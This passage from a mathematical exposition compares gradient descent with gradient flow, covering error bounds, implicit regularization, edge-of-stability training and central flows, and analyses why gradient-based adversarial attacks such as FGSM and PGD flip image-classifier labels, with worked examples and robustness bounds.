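Here c = 1/(√(2L³g(x₀)) + L²ρ), which is 1/(LM) with M replaced by a bound on the gradient's length. A nonnegative function with curvature at most L satisfies ‖∇g‖² ≤ 2Lg, and g never increases along the flow. The gradient's length is therefore at most √(2Lg(x₀)) on the path, and at most √(2Lg(x₀)) + Lρ within a distance ρ of it.

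Under strong convexity, old errors decay as fast as new ones arise, so one step size keeps the error within a given bound over any time horizon T. Under convexity alone, errors persist and add up, so the step size must shrink like 1/T. With negative curvature, errors grow, and the step size must shrink exponentially in T. For example, on −x²/2 starting from x = 1, ten steps of size 0.1 reach time 1 with an error of 0.12. Reaching time 5 with the same error takes a step size of about 0.00034, and so about 15,000 steps.

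The corollary suits training losses but not the margin function, because a successful attack makes the margin negative. The theorem doesn't have this restriction, so it covers gradient flow over the inputs of any network whose output is twice continuously differentiable.

Gradient descent sometimes needs exponentially small steps to stay close to gradient flow. Elkabetz and Cohen construct a function on which no iterate of gradient descent comes within ρ of the flow's position at time T unless the step size η is of order e^{−|λ|T}. In the first region that the flow crosses, the curvature is −a along one coordinate and −a/2 along another. Gradient descent lags by different amounts in the two coordinates, so it enters the next region off the flow's path by a distance proportional to η. There the curvature is −a in both coordinates, and the discrepancy grows like e^{at}. A third coordinate with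 strong positive curvature makes gradient descent diverge if the steps are large, so large steps can't reach the flow's position by chance.

### What the bounds give for training

Elkabetz and Cohen prove that, under mild conditions, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue of the training loss has no lower bound over the whole weight space of a network with three or more layers. One way to reach very negative curvature in a ReLU network is to multiply some layers by large factors and divide others by the same factors, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

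A flow that starts near zero avoids these badly scaled weights. It keeps the difference between the squared norms of any two layers constant, so layers that start small stay nearly equal in norm. Elkabetz and Cohen's lower bound on the curvature then depends on the size of the smallest layer and on the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. As the network fits its training data, this derivative goes to zero, and so does the bound. The curvature along the path is therefore at worst moderately negative, and Elkabetz and Cohen call this "roughly convex".

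For deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between the layers, they use this analysis to prove that gradient descent reaches the lowest possible loss. The proof covers networks with a single output and squared error, and it requires an extremely small step size. For example, the weight matrices of a three-layer network might initially multiply to a vector of length 0.2, perpendicular to the target vector. To guarantee a final loss within 0.01 of the minimum, their formula then requires a step size of at most about 5 × 10⁻²⁴.

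Their experiments on MNIST digits used far larger steps. They trained three-layer networks with 50 units in each hidden layer, some linear and some with ReLUs, using the common step size of 0.001. They then repeated each run with steps 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller and compared the weights at equal times. The weights differed between runs by only a small fraction of the distance they had travelled, and convolutional networks gave similar results.

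Elkabetz and Cohen did not compute the flow in these experiments. If the error is proportional to η, however, a run with steps 20 times smaller has a twentieth of the error, so the distance between the two runs is close to the original run's distance from the flow. The agreement between the runs is therefore good evidence that all of them were close to the flow. The linear-network theorem does not cover these ten-output classifiers, but the gap of some twenty orders of magnitude shows that the provable step sizes are a poor guide to practical ones.

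Part of the gap comes from the worst-case assumption that every error points in the direction of most negative curvature for the whole run. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) call such bounds too conservative in practice and say that theory does not explain why the fit is so close.

### A corrected flow

When steps are small, a simple formula gives most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow. Barrett and Dherin (2020) derive it in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* using backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis. They look for a slightly different equation whose solution passes closer to the steps of gradient descent than gradient flow does.

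Add a correction of order η to the flow equation:

x' = −∇g(x) + ηf₁(x).

To find f₁, expand the solution over one step. The acceleration x'' is the rate of change of −∇g(x) along the path. To leading order it equals H∇g, where H is the Hessian, because the point moves with velocity −∇g. A Taylor expansion then gives

x(η) = x₀ − η∇g + η²(f₁ + ½H∇g) + terms of order η³.

The first two terms on the right are exactly one step of gradient descent. The η² term vanishes if f₁ = −½H∇g, which equals −¼∇‖∇g‖². The corrected equation is therefore the gradient flow of a modified function,

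g(x) + (η/4)‖∇g(x)‖².

The correction reduces the one-step error from order η² to order η³, and the total error over a fixed time from order η to order η². For −x²/2 with η = 0.1, the modified function is −0.475x², and its flow starting from x = 1 is e^{0.95t}. This flow differs from gradient descent by 0.008 at time 1 and 1.8 at time 5, whereas the uncorrected flow differs by 0.12 and 31.

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same modified loss for gradient descent. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (2023) describes how to add higher-order corrections. With corrections up to order ηⁿ, the one-step error is of order η^{n+2}.

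The added term penalises steep regions. Barrett and Dherin argue that it steers training towards flatter minima, and that this helps explain why networks trained with larger steps often do better on new data. They illustrate this with a model that has two weights, a and b, and predicts abx from x. Every pair of weights with the right product fits the data perfectly, so the minima form a curve. With larger steps, gradient descent ended at points on this curve with smaller weights.

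Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, analyse this model exactly, along with its extension to many hidden units. After rescaling, the loss for one hidden unit is ½(ab − Φ)², where Φ is the target for the product. Write r = ab − Φ for the residual. The flow satisfies a' = −rb and b' = −ra, so a² − b² stays constant. Gradient descent replaces a with a − ηrb and b with b − ηra, which multiplies a² − b² by exactly

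1 − η²r²

at each step. The corrected flow reproduces this shrinkage to leading order, since along it a² − b² decays at the rate ηr² per unit of time.

Gradient descent therefore ends at a different minimum from the flow. At a minimum of this loss, the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is a² + b². With Φ = 1 and starting weights a = 2 and b = 0, the flow keeps a² − b² = 4 and ends with a sharpness of 4.47. Gradient descent with η = 0.4 reduces a² − b² to 3.06 and ends with a sharpness of 3.65. The difference is harmless here because the model makes the same predictions at both minima, but in a larger network, different weights with the same training loss can behave differently on new data.

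Beneventano and Woodworth also prove that, for step sizes up to about 2 divided by the sharpness, gradient descent reduces the loss by at least a fixed factor per step after an initial phase. The slower gradient descent converges, the more a² − b² shrinks, because the residual reduces it over more steps. They conclude that gradient flow can be a misleading stand-in for gradient descent, especially at moderate or large step sizes.

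### The stability limit

Corrections in powers of η fail when the steps are too large for the curvature. On g(x) = ax²/2, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa. For ηa < 1, gradient descent approaches the minimum from one side, as the flow does. For ηa between 1 and 2 it jumps across the minimum at every step, but the jumps become smaller. If ηa exceeds 2, the factor is below −1 and the jumps grow without limit. On a quadratic function in many dimensions, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Gradient descent is therefore stable along every direction of positive curvature only if

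η < 2/sharpness.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the limit on step size with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. Gradient descent converges with a step size of 0.09 and diverges with 0.11, although the flow always converges. A gradient flow in one dimension cannot reproduce gradient descent's jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, because it would have to pass through the minimum, where it would stop.

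Negative curvature magnifies errors at any step size, while positive curvature causes instability only above the limit. The limit also determines where gradient descent can settle. Nar and Sastry (2018), in *Step Size Matters in Deep Learning*, consider

g(x) = (x² + 1)(x − 1)²(x − 2)²,

which has minima at x = 1, with curvature 4, and at x = 2, with curvature 10. The corresponding limits on the step size are 0.5 and 0.2. A flow that starts close to 2 converges to 2. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.3 cannot settle there unless it lands exactly on the minimum, so if it converges from a random start, it almost certainly converges to 1.

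### Training at the edge of stability

For a real training loss, the sharpness changes as the weights move. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tracked the sharpness while training many kinds of network with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient from all the training data at every step. The sharpness tended to rise as long as it was below 2/η. They call this progressive sharpening and do not know its cause. The effect was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on small datasets.

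To compare training with the flow, they solved the flow equation with a Runge–Kutta method, which uses four gradient evaluations per step and is much more accurate than Euler's method. For many networks, gradient descent with any step size η closely followed this solution until the sharpness reached 2/η, then left it. Runs with different step sizes followed the same path at first, and those with larger steps left it earlier.

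All the small image classifiers built from smooth components followed the flow, but only some of those with ReLUs or other kinked components did. Three standard image networks also followed it, even though they contain ReLUs. A deep linear network and a Transformer trained on text did not, even below the stability limit.

Once the sharpness passed 2/η, the weights began to oscillate with growing amplitude along the direction of greatest curvature, as they would on a quadratic. On a quadratic they would have diverged, but here the sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above 2/η. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. In one run they reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, and the sharpness immediately began to rise again.

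Keeping the step size below the stability limit throughout training can be very slow. Along the gradient flow for VGG, a standard image network, trained on 32 × 32 colour photographs, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A stable step size would have to be below 0.0009, so training to 99% accuracy would take at least 16,622 steps. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.16 took 329 steps. For this network, any practical step size takes gradient descent off the path of the flow.

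In stochastic gradient descent, the sharpness need not settle at 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that smaller batches kept it lower. Large steps also keep it low, so using random batches does not make training follow the path of plain gradient flow again.

### A flow for the edge of stability

The third derivatives of the loss explain why training does not diverge at this limit. Cohen, Damian and colleagues, who credit the idea to earlier work, consider weights that jump back and forth around a central point x̄ along the top eigenvector u of the Hessian. Let q be the current displacement and S the sharpness. The gradient at x̄ + qu is

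∇g(x̄) + qSu + ½q²∇S(x̄) + terms of order q³.

The second term drives the jumps. It changes sign with q, so it cancels on average. The third term does not cancel, because q² is never negative. It pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and the push grows with the square of the jumps. When the sharpness is above 2/η, the jumps grow until they bring it below 2/η, and then they shrink.

Averaging over the jumps gives a smooth path that satisfies

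x' = −∇g(x) − ½σ²∇S(x),

where σ² is the average of q². To determine σ², Cohen, Damian and colleagues require the sharpness to stay at 2/η. By the chain rule its rate of change is −∇S·∇g − ½σ²‖∇S‖², which is zero when

σ² = −2∇S·∇g / ‖∇S‖².

This value is positive whenever the plain flow would increase the sharpness. With it, the equation removes from −∇g exactly the part that would raise the sharpness. The full version, called the central flow, allows any number of Hessian eigenvalues to reach 2/η and reduces to plain gradient flow when none do. The training loss never increases along the central flow, but from any given point it falls no faster than it would under the plain flow.

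Tests of the central flow covered six types of network, including convolutional networks and Transformers. In a small image Transformer with a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second eigenvalue reached it at about step 3,600. From then on, gradient descent moved further and further from the plain flow but stayed close to the central flow. The central flow also predicted the size of the jumps along each direction.

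The derivation is informal, and the tests used small datasets, such as one of 1,000 images from four classes. The tests also excluded ReLU networks, because the equation needs third derivatives. The predictions became less accurate at large step sizes, and errors built up more often with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, than with squared error. Cohen, Damian and colleagues leave random batches to future work.

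They also measured how much Barrett and Dherin's correction contributes. Below the stability limit, it made the flow slightly more accurate, but the plain flow was already close to gradient descent. At the edge of stability, neither flow followed gradient descent. In these networks, most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow came from the jumps, not from the ordinary Euler error.

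This result bears on a test that Barrett and Dherin used to support their account of flatter minima. They added the gradient penalty to the loss explicitly, and accuracy on new images improved. Cohen, Damian and colleagues point out that an explicit penalty also lowers the stability limit. With a step size of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.01‖∇g‖², the sharpness levelled off near 78 instead of 200. The improvement could therefore come from the lower sharpness, and if so, it would not show that the small correction matters in ordinary training.

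### Functions with kinks

The error bounds above require a continuous gradient, which ReLU networks do not have. On a function with kinks, the flow is a solution of the differential inclusion x' ∈ −∂g(x), where ∂g is the Clarke subdifferential. Gradient descent becomes the subgradient method,

x_{k+1} = x_k − ηv_k, with v_k any member of ∂g(x_k).

As η goes to zero, these steps still approach solutions of the inclusion. Suppose every subgradient has length at most M. The broken lines through the points x_k then have speed at most M, so by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem they converge to a limit curve along some sequence of step sizes going to zero. At each moment, the velocity of a broken line belongs to −∂g at a point within Mη of its current position. The velocity of the limit curve is a limit of averages of such velocities. The set ∂g(x) contains all averages of its members and all limits of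 subgradients at points converging to x, so the limit curve satisfies the inclusion at almost every time.

The function g(x₁, x₂) = |x₁| + x₂/2 shows why averages are necessary. Its flow from (1, 0) reaches the line x₁ = 0 and then slides along it with velocity (0, −½). Gradient descent instead zigzags across the line, with its velocity alternating between (−1, −½) and (1, −½). These two velocities average to the sliding velocity, and smaller steps make the zigzag narrower.

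Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues use a version of this result for the subgradient method with random noise and step sizes that shrink gradually to zero. If the points stay bounded, later and later stretches of the run approach solutions of the inclusion. This and the chain rule they prove for networks imply that every limit point of the method is stationary, meaning that the Clarke subdifferential there contains 0.

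These results establish convergence but not its rate. Elkabetz and Cohen know of no version of their general error theorem for the inclusion, and they apply the theorem only within regions where the loss is smooth. A bound like e^{LT} is impossible in general. For example, on g(x) = −|x|, two flows that start a billionth of a unit either side of 0 are 2 units apart at time 1.

For convex functions, which have no ridges, the gap between the flow and the subgradient steps is easy to bound. For any subgradients v at x and v_k at x_k, convexity gives (v − v_k)·(x − x_k) ≥ 0, so the gap can grow only because the broken line has moved away from x_k since its last update. The squared gap therefore grows at a rate of at most 4M²η, and the gap at time T is at most 2M√(ηT). This bound shrinks more slowly than the bound for smooth functions as η goes to zero, and it need not hold for the margin of a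 ReLU network, which is generally not convex.

In an attack on a ReLU network, Euler error comes only from the kinks. Between kinks the gradient is constant, so the correction (η/4)‖∇g‖² is constant too, and the sharpness that governs training has no direct counterpart. When the flow crosses a single kink, gradient descent may use the old gradient for up to one step too long, which displaces it by at most η times the size of the jump in the gradient. With many kinks, an early displacement can change which kinks the path crosses later.

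Gradient descent stays close to gradient flow at any step size if the function is nearly linear. Suppose that every gradient in a ball around the input lies within r of a fixed vector v. As long as both paths stay in the ball, their velocities differ by at most 2r, so at time T they are at most 2rT apart. By then the flow has moved at least (‖v‖ − r)T from its start. If r is a tenth of ‖v‖, the gap is at most about 22% of the distance the flow has moved, even if gradient descent takes a single step of size T.

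## Why a flow on the margin flips the label

An attack only needs to reach a point where the margin is negative, so it does not have to stay close to gradient flow. A flow over the input is certain to reach such a point if the norm of the margin's gradient stays large enough over a large enough region, because the margin then falls by at least a fixed amount per unit of distance.

### The gradient lower bound

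Let m = g(x₀) be the margin at the starting input. Suppose ‖∇g(x)‖ ≥ c > 0 for every x in a ball around x₀ of radius R > m/c. Then the gradient flow from x₀ reaches the decision boundary along a path of length at most m/c, in time at most m/c².

This holds because g falls at a rate of ‖∇g‖ per unit of length. While the flow is in the ball, this rate is at least c, so after a length s the margin is at most m − cs, which is positive only while s < m/c. The distance from x₀ is at most s, so the flow would have to travel at least R to leave the ball, and by then the margin would already have reached zero.

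The flow cannot stall either, because its speed in the ball is at least c. The margin falls at a rate of at least c², so it reaches zero by time m/c². The gradient there still has norm at least c, so the margin turns negative immediately afterwards.

For a linear classifier, both bounds are exact. For a ReLU network, c has to be a lower bound on the length of the shortest vector in the Clarke subdifferential, since otherwise the flow could stop at a kink.

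Daniely and Schacham end their proof for random ReLU networks with this argument. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses it with explicit constants. There, the margin is at most a, the input gradient at x₀ has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C of x₀, so its length is at least 2C/3 throughout that ball. A flow of length 2a/C therefore lowers the margin by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the label flips.

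Before the flow crosses the boundary, the margin is positive everywhere on its path, so the bound c needs to hold only at points of the ball where the margin is positive. Chatterjee (2022), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, makes a similar allowance in a theorem about training, where h is a nonnegative function such as the training loss and x is the weights. If ‖∇h‖² ≥ αh throughout a ball of radius r around x₀, and 4h(x₀) < r²α, then the flow stays in the ball and h converges to zero. The proof shows that the flow travels a distance of at most 2√(h(x₀)/α). Setting h = g² and α = 4c² turns the condition on r into r > m/c and the distance bound into m/c, so the two results rest on the same calculation. However, training only has to bring the loss toward zero, while an attack has to push the margin below zero.

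### Comparison with the shortest perturbation

The lemma gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, and an upper limit on the gradient's length gives a lower limit on that distance. If ‖∇g‖ ≤ L throughout the ball, the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, so any perturbation that stays in the ball and reduces the margin to zero must have length at least m/L. A perturbation that leaves the ball is longer than m/c, and so longer than m/L. The flow's perturbation is therefore at most L/c times as long as the shortest one that reaches the boundary. Under Daniely and Mehalel's conditions, the gradient's length in the ball stays between two thirds and four thirds of its value at x₀, so the factor is at most 2.

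The lower limit m/L also serves as a guarantee of robustness. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) derives it with a constant L that only has to hold near the input. A constant for the whole input space would give a poor guarantee even for an ideal classifier. The output of such a classifier would be nearly flat over large regions and change sharply between them, and the sharp changes would determine L everywhere.

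*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews networks built so that L is known in advance. Evaluating such a network once gives the margin, and dividing the margin by L gives a distance within which no perturbation can change the label. For an ordinary network, L is unknown. Multiplying together the largest stretching factor of each layer gives an upper bound on L, but this bound is usually so loose that the guaranteed distance is too small to be useful.

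In the ideal case L = c, the flow finds the shortest perturbation. The signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, and its flow runs straight to the nearest boundary point. The flow is not unique from a point equally close to several boundary points. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that any binary classifier whose two classes are closed sets has the same labels as some function of this kind. So L/c depends on the function f and not just on its labels, and two networks that label every input the same way could still differ in how directly gradient flow leads to the boundary.

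### Gradient descent without the flow

Gradient descent also flips the label under these conditions if its steps are not too large, and one can prove this without comparing it with the flow. Suppose g is β-smooth, which means that its gradient has Lipschitz constant β. Then, for any points u and v,

g(v) ≤ g(u) + ∇g(u)·(v − u) + (β/2)‖v − u‖².

Taking u = x_k and v = x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇g(x_k) gives

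g(x_{k+1}) ≤ g(x_k) − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇g(x_k)‖².

If η ≤ 1/β, the factor in brackets is at least ½. The step has length η‖∇g(x_k)‖, so the margin falls per unit of distance by at least ½‖∇g(x_k)‖, which is at least c/2. The steps up to the last point with a positive margin therefore have total length less than 2m/c. If the bound c holds on a ball of that radius, all of these points lie inside it.

Each step also lowers the margin by at least ηc²/2. The margin is therefore zero or negative after at most 2m/(ηc²) steps, rounded up.

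The last step may overshoot the boundary, which adds at most η times the length of the gradient to the path's length. An attacker can shorten the perturbation by ending that step at the boundary. The inequality also holds for the shortened step, so the path then has length at most 2m/c.

The factor of 2 comes from allowing steps as large as 1/β. For a smaller step size η, the bound is m/c divided by 1 − βη/2, which approaches the flow's bound as η goes to zero. *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow* finds the same factor for paths that lead to a minimum. When the squared gradient norm is at least 2μ times the function's height above its minimum, the flow's length is at most √(β/μ) times the distance to the nearest minimum. For gradient descent with steps up to 1/β, the bound is twice as large.

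The limit on η does not depend on how long the attack runs or on the sign of the curvature. When the curvature is negative, keeping gradient descent close to the flow can require exponentially small steps. The attack can succeed without such small steps, even though the two paths may separate and cross the boundary at different points. The argument does not cover ReLU networks, whose gradients jump and so have no Lipschitz constant.

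### An example with an ellipse

Let

g(x) = (x₁² + 4x₂² − 1)/2

and start at (2, 1), where the margin is 3.5. The label flips inside the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 1. The gradient is (x₁, 4x₂), and its length is more than 1 wherever the margin is positive, since x₁² + 16x₂² ≥ x₁² + 4x₂² > 1. The gradient vanishes at the origin, and no ball around (2, 1) satisfies the lemma's condition at all of its points. With the condition restricted to points of positive margin, the lemma applies with c = 1 and bounds both the flow's length and its time by 3.5.

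The flow is x(t) = (2e^{−t}, e^{−4t}). The second coordinate shrinks faster, so the path drops steeply at first and then bends to the left. It crosses the boundary at t ≈ 0.70, after travelling a length of 1.43.

| Method | Point reached | Distance from (2, 1) | Does the label flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest boundary point | (0.933, 0.179) | 1.346 | At the boundary |
| Gradient flow | (0.993, 0.061) | 1.377 | At t ≈ 0.70 |
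| One linearised step | (1.65, 0.30) | 0.783 | No, the margin is still 1.04 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | (0.957, 0.028) | 1.426 | At step 7 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.25 | (0.844, 0) | 1.529 | At step 3 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.6 | None, x₂ diverges | – | No |

The flow's perturbation is only about 2% longer than the shortest one, much better than the lemma guarantees. The lower limit m/L is loose too. Within 0.54 of the start, the gradient's length reaches about 6.5, so the guaranteed distance is 3.5/6.5, or about 0.54, compared with a true distance of 1.346. (None of these perturbations is small relative to the input, whose norm is 2.24. The example illustrates how the paths behave, not how vulnerable real networks are.)

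The linearised step has length g/‖∇g‖, which would reach the boundary exactly if g were linear. Here the gradient's length falls from 4.47 to 2.04 along the step, so the margin falls by less than the linear prediction. The flow flips the label easily, but no single gradient step from (2, 1) can do so, however long, because the straight line along the initial gradient misses the ellipse. The lemma bounds only the gradient's length, and a single step works only if the gradient also keeps roughly the same direction, which near-linearity ensures.

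Gradient descent with η = 0.25, the largest step the proof allows since β = 4, first moves to (1.5, 0). The flow is at (1.56, 0.37) at the same time, so the gap between them is more than a quarter of the distance to the boundary. Descent then moves along the x₁-axis and enters the ellipse at (1, 0), within three steps.

With η = 0.6, which is above the stability limit of 2/β = 0.5, each step multiplies x₂ by −1.4, so x₂ changes sign and grows in magnitude. The second step goes from (0.8, −1.4) to (0.32, 1.96) and passes through (0.6, 0), which is inside the ellipse. The attack misses this target region because it checks the label only at the end of each step.

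### When the flow stops at a positive margin

Without a lower bound on the gradient, the flow can come to rest before it reaches the boundary. For

g(x) = ‖x‖²/2 + 1

the flow is x₀e^{−t}. It approaches the origin, where the gradient vanishes and the margin is 1. In this case the attack fails for a good reason, since the margin is at least 1 everywhere and no input has the other label.

In other cases the flow fails although the label does change nearby. Consider the one-dimensional margin

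g(x) = 1 + x² − x³.

The margin has a local minimum of 1 at x = 0 and a local maximum at x = 2/3. To the right of the maximum it falls, becoming negative beyond x ≈ 1.466. From x₀ = 0.6 the flow moves left and converges to 0, while from x₀ = 0.7 it moves right and flips the label. The input at 0.6 has an adversary within a distance of 0.87, but gradient flow never finds it because the margin would first have to rise, though only by 0.004.

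A successful attack proves that an adversarial perturbation exists, because anyone can check the label at the point it reached, but a failed attack only shows that the points it tried were not adversarial. Brau and colleagues describe how defences have repeatedly withstood the known attacks and later failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. A defence can also make the computed gradients misleading, so that an attack fails even where no minimum of the true margin would stop it.

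A proof of robustness has to cover every point within the stated distance, as m/L does. Brau and colleagues note that deciding this exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is impractical for large networks in the worst case. Whether robustness can be proved is also separate from how robust a classifier is. A linear classifier's exact distance to the boundary can be computed but may be tiny, and there may be no practical way to prove that a hard-to-fool network is robust.

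### Margin or loss

With two labels, the flow on the logistic loss log(1 + e^{−g}) follows the same path as the flow on the margin, only 1 + e^g times more slowly. The length bound m/c therefore still holds, but integrating this factor from 0 to m gives a time bound of

(m + e^m − 1)/c²

instead of m/c².

On a computer, the slowdown can make the attack fail. At a margin of 110, the factor 1/(1 + e^g) is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is smaller than any positive number in the standard 32-bit format. The computed gradient of the loss is then zero, and the attack does not change the input. Multiplying f by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes neither the labels nor the path of the exact flow. The choice of function matters even in exact arithmetic, because a flow that lowers g² instead of g follows the same path but slows down near the boundary and never crosses it.

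With more than two classes, the path can change. The classifier computes a score z_j for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Let y be the class it picks at x₀, and let g_j = z_y − z_j for every other class j. The label changes as soon as any g_j becomes negative, so the margin is the smallest g_j.

The lemma applies to each g_j separately. If the gradient of g_j has length at least c_j in a large enough ball, the flow on g_j changes the label within a length of g_j(x₀)/c_j. The new label need not be j, since a third class may have an even higher score. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives the corresponding lower limit, which is that no perturbation shorter than the smallest of the ratios g_j(x₀)/L_j can change the label, where L_j is a local Lipschitz constant of g_j.

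The usual loss for several classes is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where each probability p_j is proportional to e^{z_j}. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, expand its input gradient into a sum over the other classes, which in the present notation is

−Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇g_j.

An attack on the loss therefore moves in a weighted average of the directions that favour the other classes. If one of those classes is much more probable than the rest, the average is nearly the direction that lowers the margin. If several are about equally probable, their directions can partly cancel.

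Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example in which this cancellation defeats the attack. A linear classifier on two inputs has the scores

z₁ = −x₂, z₂ = −x₁, z₃ = x₁.

At (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, so the classifier picks class 1. The attacker may move the point by up to 0.8. Within that distance, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the label is still 1. If the attacker lowers the margin z₁ − z₃ instead, the point moves diagonally to (0.57, −0.43), where class 3 has the highest score.

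The flow on z₁ − z₃ reaches the boundary after a length of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The flow on the loss gives equal weight to classes 2 and 3, whose sideways contributions cancel, so it moves straight up and reaches the boundary after a length of 1. Even without an exact tie, starting from (0.01, −1), the loss flow drifts only slightly sideways and reaches the boundary after a length of about 0.97, which is still more than the budget allows.

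Even with no restriction on the path, an output with the correct label can have a higher loss than one with a wrong label. Robey and colleagues compare two such outputs, described here for ten classes. In the first, the correct class has a probability just above 0.1 and the others are all close to 0.1, so the label is correct but the loss is about 2.3. In the second, the correct class has a probability just below 0.5 and one other class has a probability just above 0.5, so the label is wrong but the loss is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises the loss would prefer the first output. Maximising z_j − z_y over all other classes j and all permitted perturbations instead finds a wrong label whenever one exists. This holds for the exact maximum, which gradient steps may not reach.

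Robey and colleagues therefore run a separate attack towards every other class and keep the best result. On leading robust classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes, this method matched AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and ran about five times faster on average. However, the number of attacks grows with the number of classes.

Yu and colleagues instead blame much of the weakness of cross-entropy attacks on rounding errors. They still use cross-entropy, but first rescale the scores according to the gap between the two highest, so that the gradient does not become too small to compute accurately. In their experiments on MNIST and two collections of small photographs, the rescaled loss produced stronger attacks than losses based on the margin alone. They suggest that margin losses may lose useful information by ignoring the scores of all but two classes.

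## Signed steps and other norms: the flow behind FGSM and PGD

Many common attacks do not step along the gradient itself. They keep the sign of each of its coordinates and discard the size. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used to test the linearity hypothesis, moves the input once, to

x₀ + ε sign(∇J(x₀)).

Here J(x) is the loss at the input x with the label held fixed, and the budget ε is the largest change allowed to any coordinate. With two labels, the gradients of J and of the margin g point in opposite directions, so we can also write the FGSM output as x₀ − ε sign(∇g(x₀)). Every coordinate with a nonzero derivative moves by exactly ε.

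The PGD attack (for projected gradient descent) takes smaller signed steps and returns to the budget after each one:

x_{k+1} = clip(x_k − τ sign(∇g(x_k))).

The step size τ is how far each coordinate moves in one step. If a coordinate ends up more than ε from its value in x₀, clipping moves it back to the nearest permitted value. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, distinguish PGD from iterated FGSM, although other papers often use the two names for the same attack. In their terms, iterated FGSM starts at x₀ and takes n steps of size ε/n, so it cannot leave the budget. PGD starts at a random point within the budget and may take larger steps, so it needs clipping.

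### Why signed steps do not follow gradient flow

Gradient descent approaches gradient flow as its step size shrinks, but signed steps do not. The margin g(x) = (x₁² + 4x₂² − 1)/2 from earlier has two positive derivatives at the starting point (2, 1), so each signed step lowers both coordinates by τ. Five steps of size 0.1 lead to (1.5, 0.5), and so do 500 steps of size 0.001. Gradient flow never passes through that point, because its second coordinate is about 0.32 when its first is 1.5.

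Tao and colleagues describe a signed step as a gradient step with a separate step size for each coordinate, which is τ divided by the absolute value of that coordinate's derivative. Shrinking τ shrinks all these step sizes in proportion, so the direction of the step does not change. The cosine of the angle between the signed direction and the gradient is

‖∇g‖₁ / (√d ‖∇g‖₂).

The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector equals 1 only when all the derivatives have the same magnitude. If the derivatives resemble independent draws from a zero-mean Gaussian, the cosine is about 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees.

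Some papers nevertheless model these attacks with ordinary gradient flow. *Adversarial Attack Based on Prediction-Correction* (2023) obtains a differential equation from iterated FGSM by leaving out both the sign and the clipping. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) uses a flow that follows ∇J inside the budget and ignores the gradient in coordinates that have reached their limit. Both equations describe an attack with unsigned steps. Haldar and Song's equation, as written, also keeps a coordinate at its limit permanently, whereas a clipped attack would let it return if the gradient later pointed back into the budget.

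### Steepest descent in an ℓp norm

Signed steps follow a different flow, the one that lowers the margin fastest under a limit on its speed in the ℓ∞ norm. The same derivation works for any ℓp norm, ‖v‖_p = (Σ|v_i|^p)^{1/p}.

Suppose the input moves with velocity v, where ‖v‖_p ≤ 1. The margin changes at the rate ∇g·v. Let q be the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality, which generalises the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

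∇g·v ≥ −‖∇g‖_q ‖v‖_p ≥ −‖∇g‖_q.

The margin therefore cannot fall faster than ‖∇g‖_q. For p between 1 and ∞, it falls at exactly this rate when

v_i = −sign(∂_i g) · (|∂_i g| / ‖∇g‖_q)^{q−1},

where ∂_i g is the derivative of g in coordinate i. For p = 2 the exponent is 1 and v is −∇g/‖∇g‖₂, the normalised gradient. For p = ∞, q is 1, the exponent is 0 and only the sign remains. For p = 1, the fastest descent changes only the coordinate with the largest derivative, or any mixture of such coordinates if several are tied. When the gradient is (3, 4), the three cases are as follows.

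| Norm that limits the speed | Velocity | Rate at which the margin falls |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, −1) | 4 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | (−1, −1) | 7 |

The rates are not directly comparable, because a velocity of (−1, −1) has Euclidean length 1.41.

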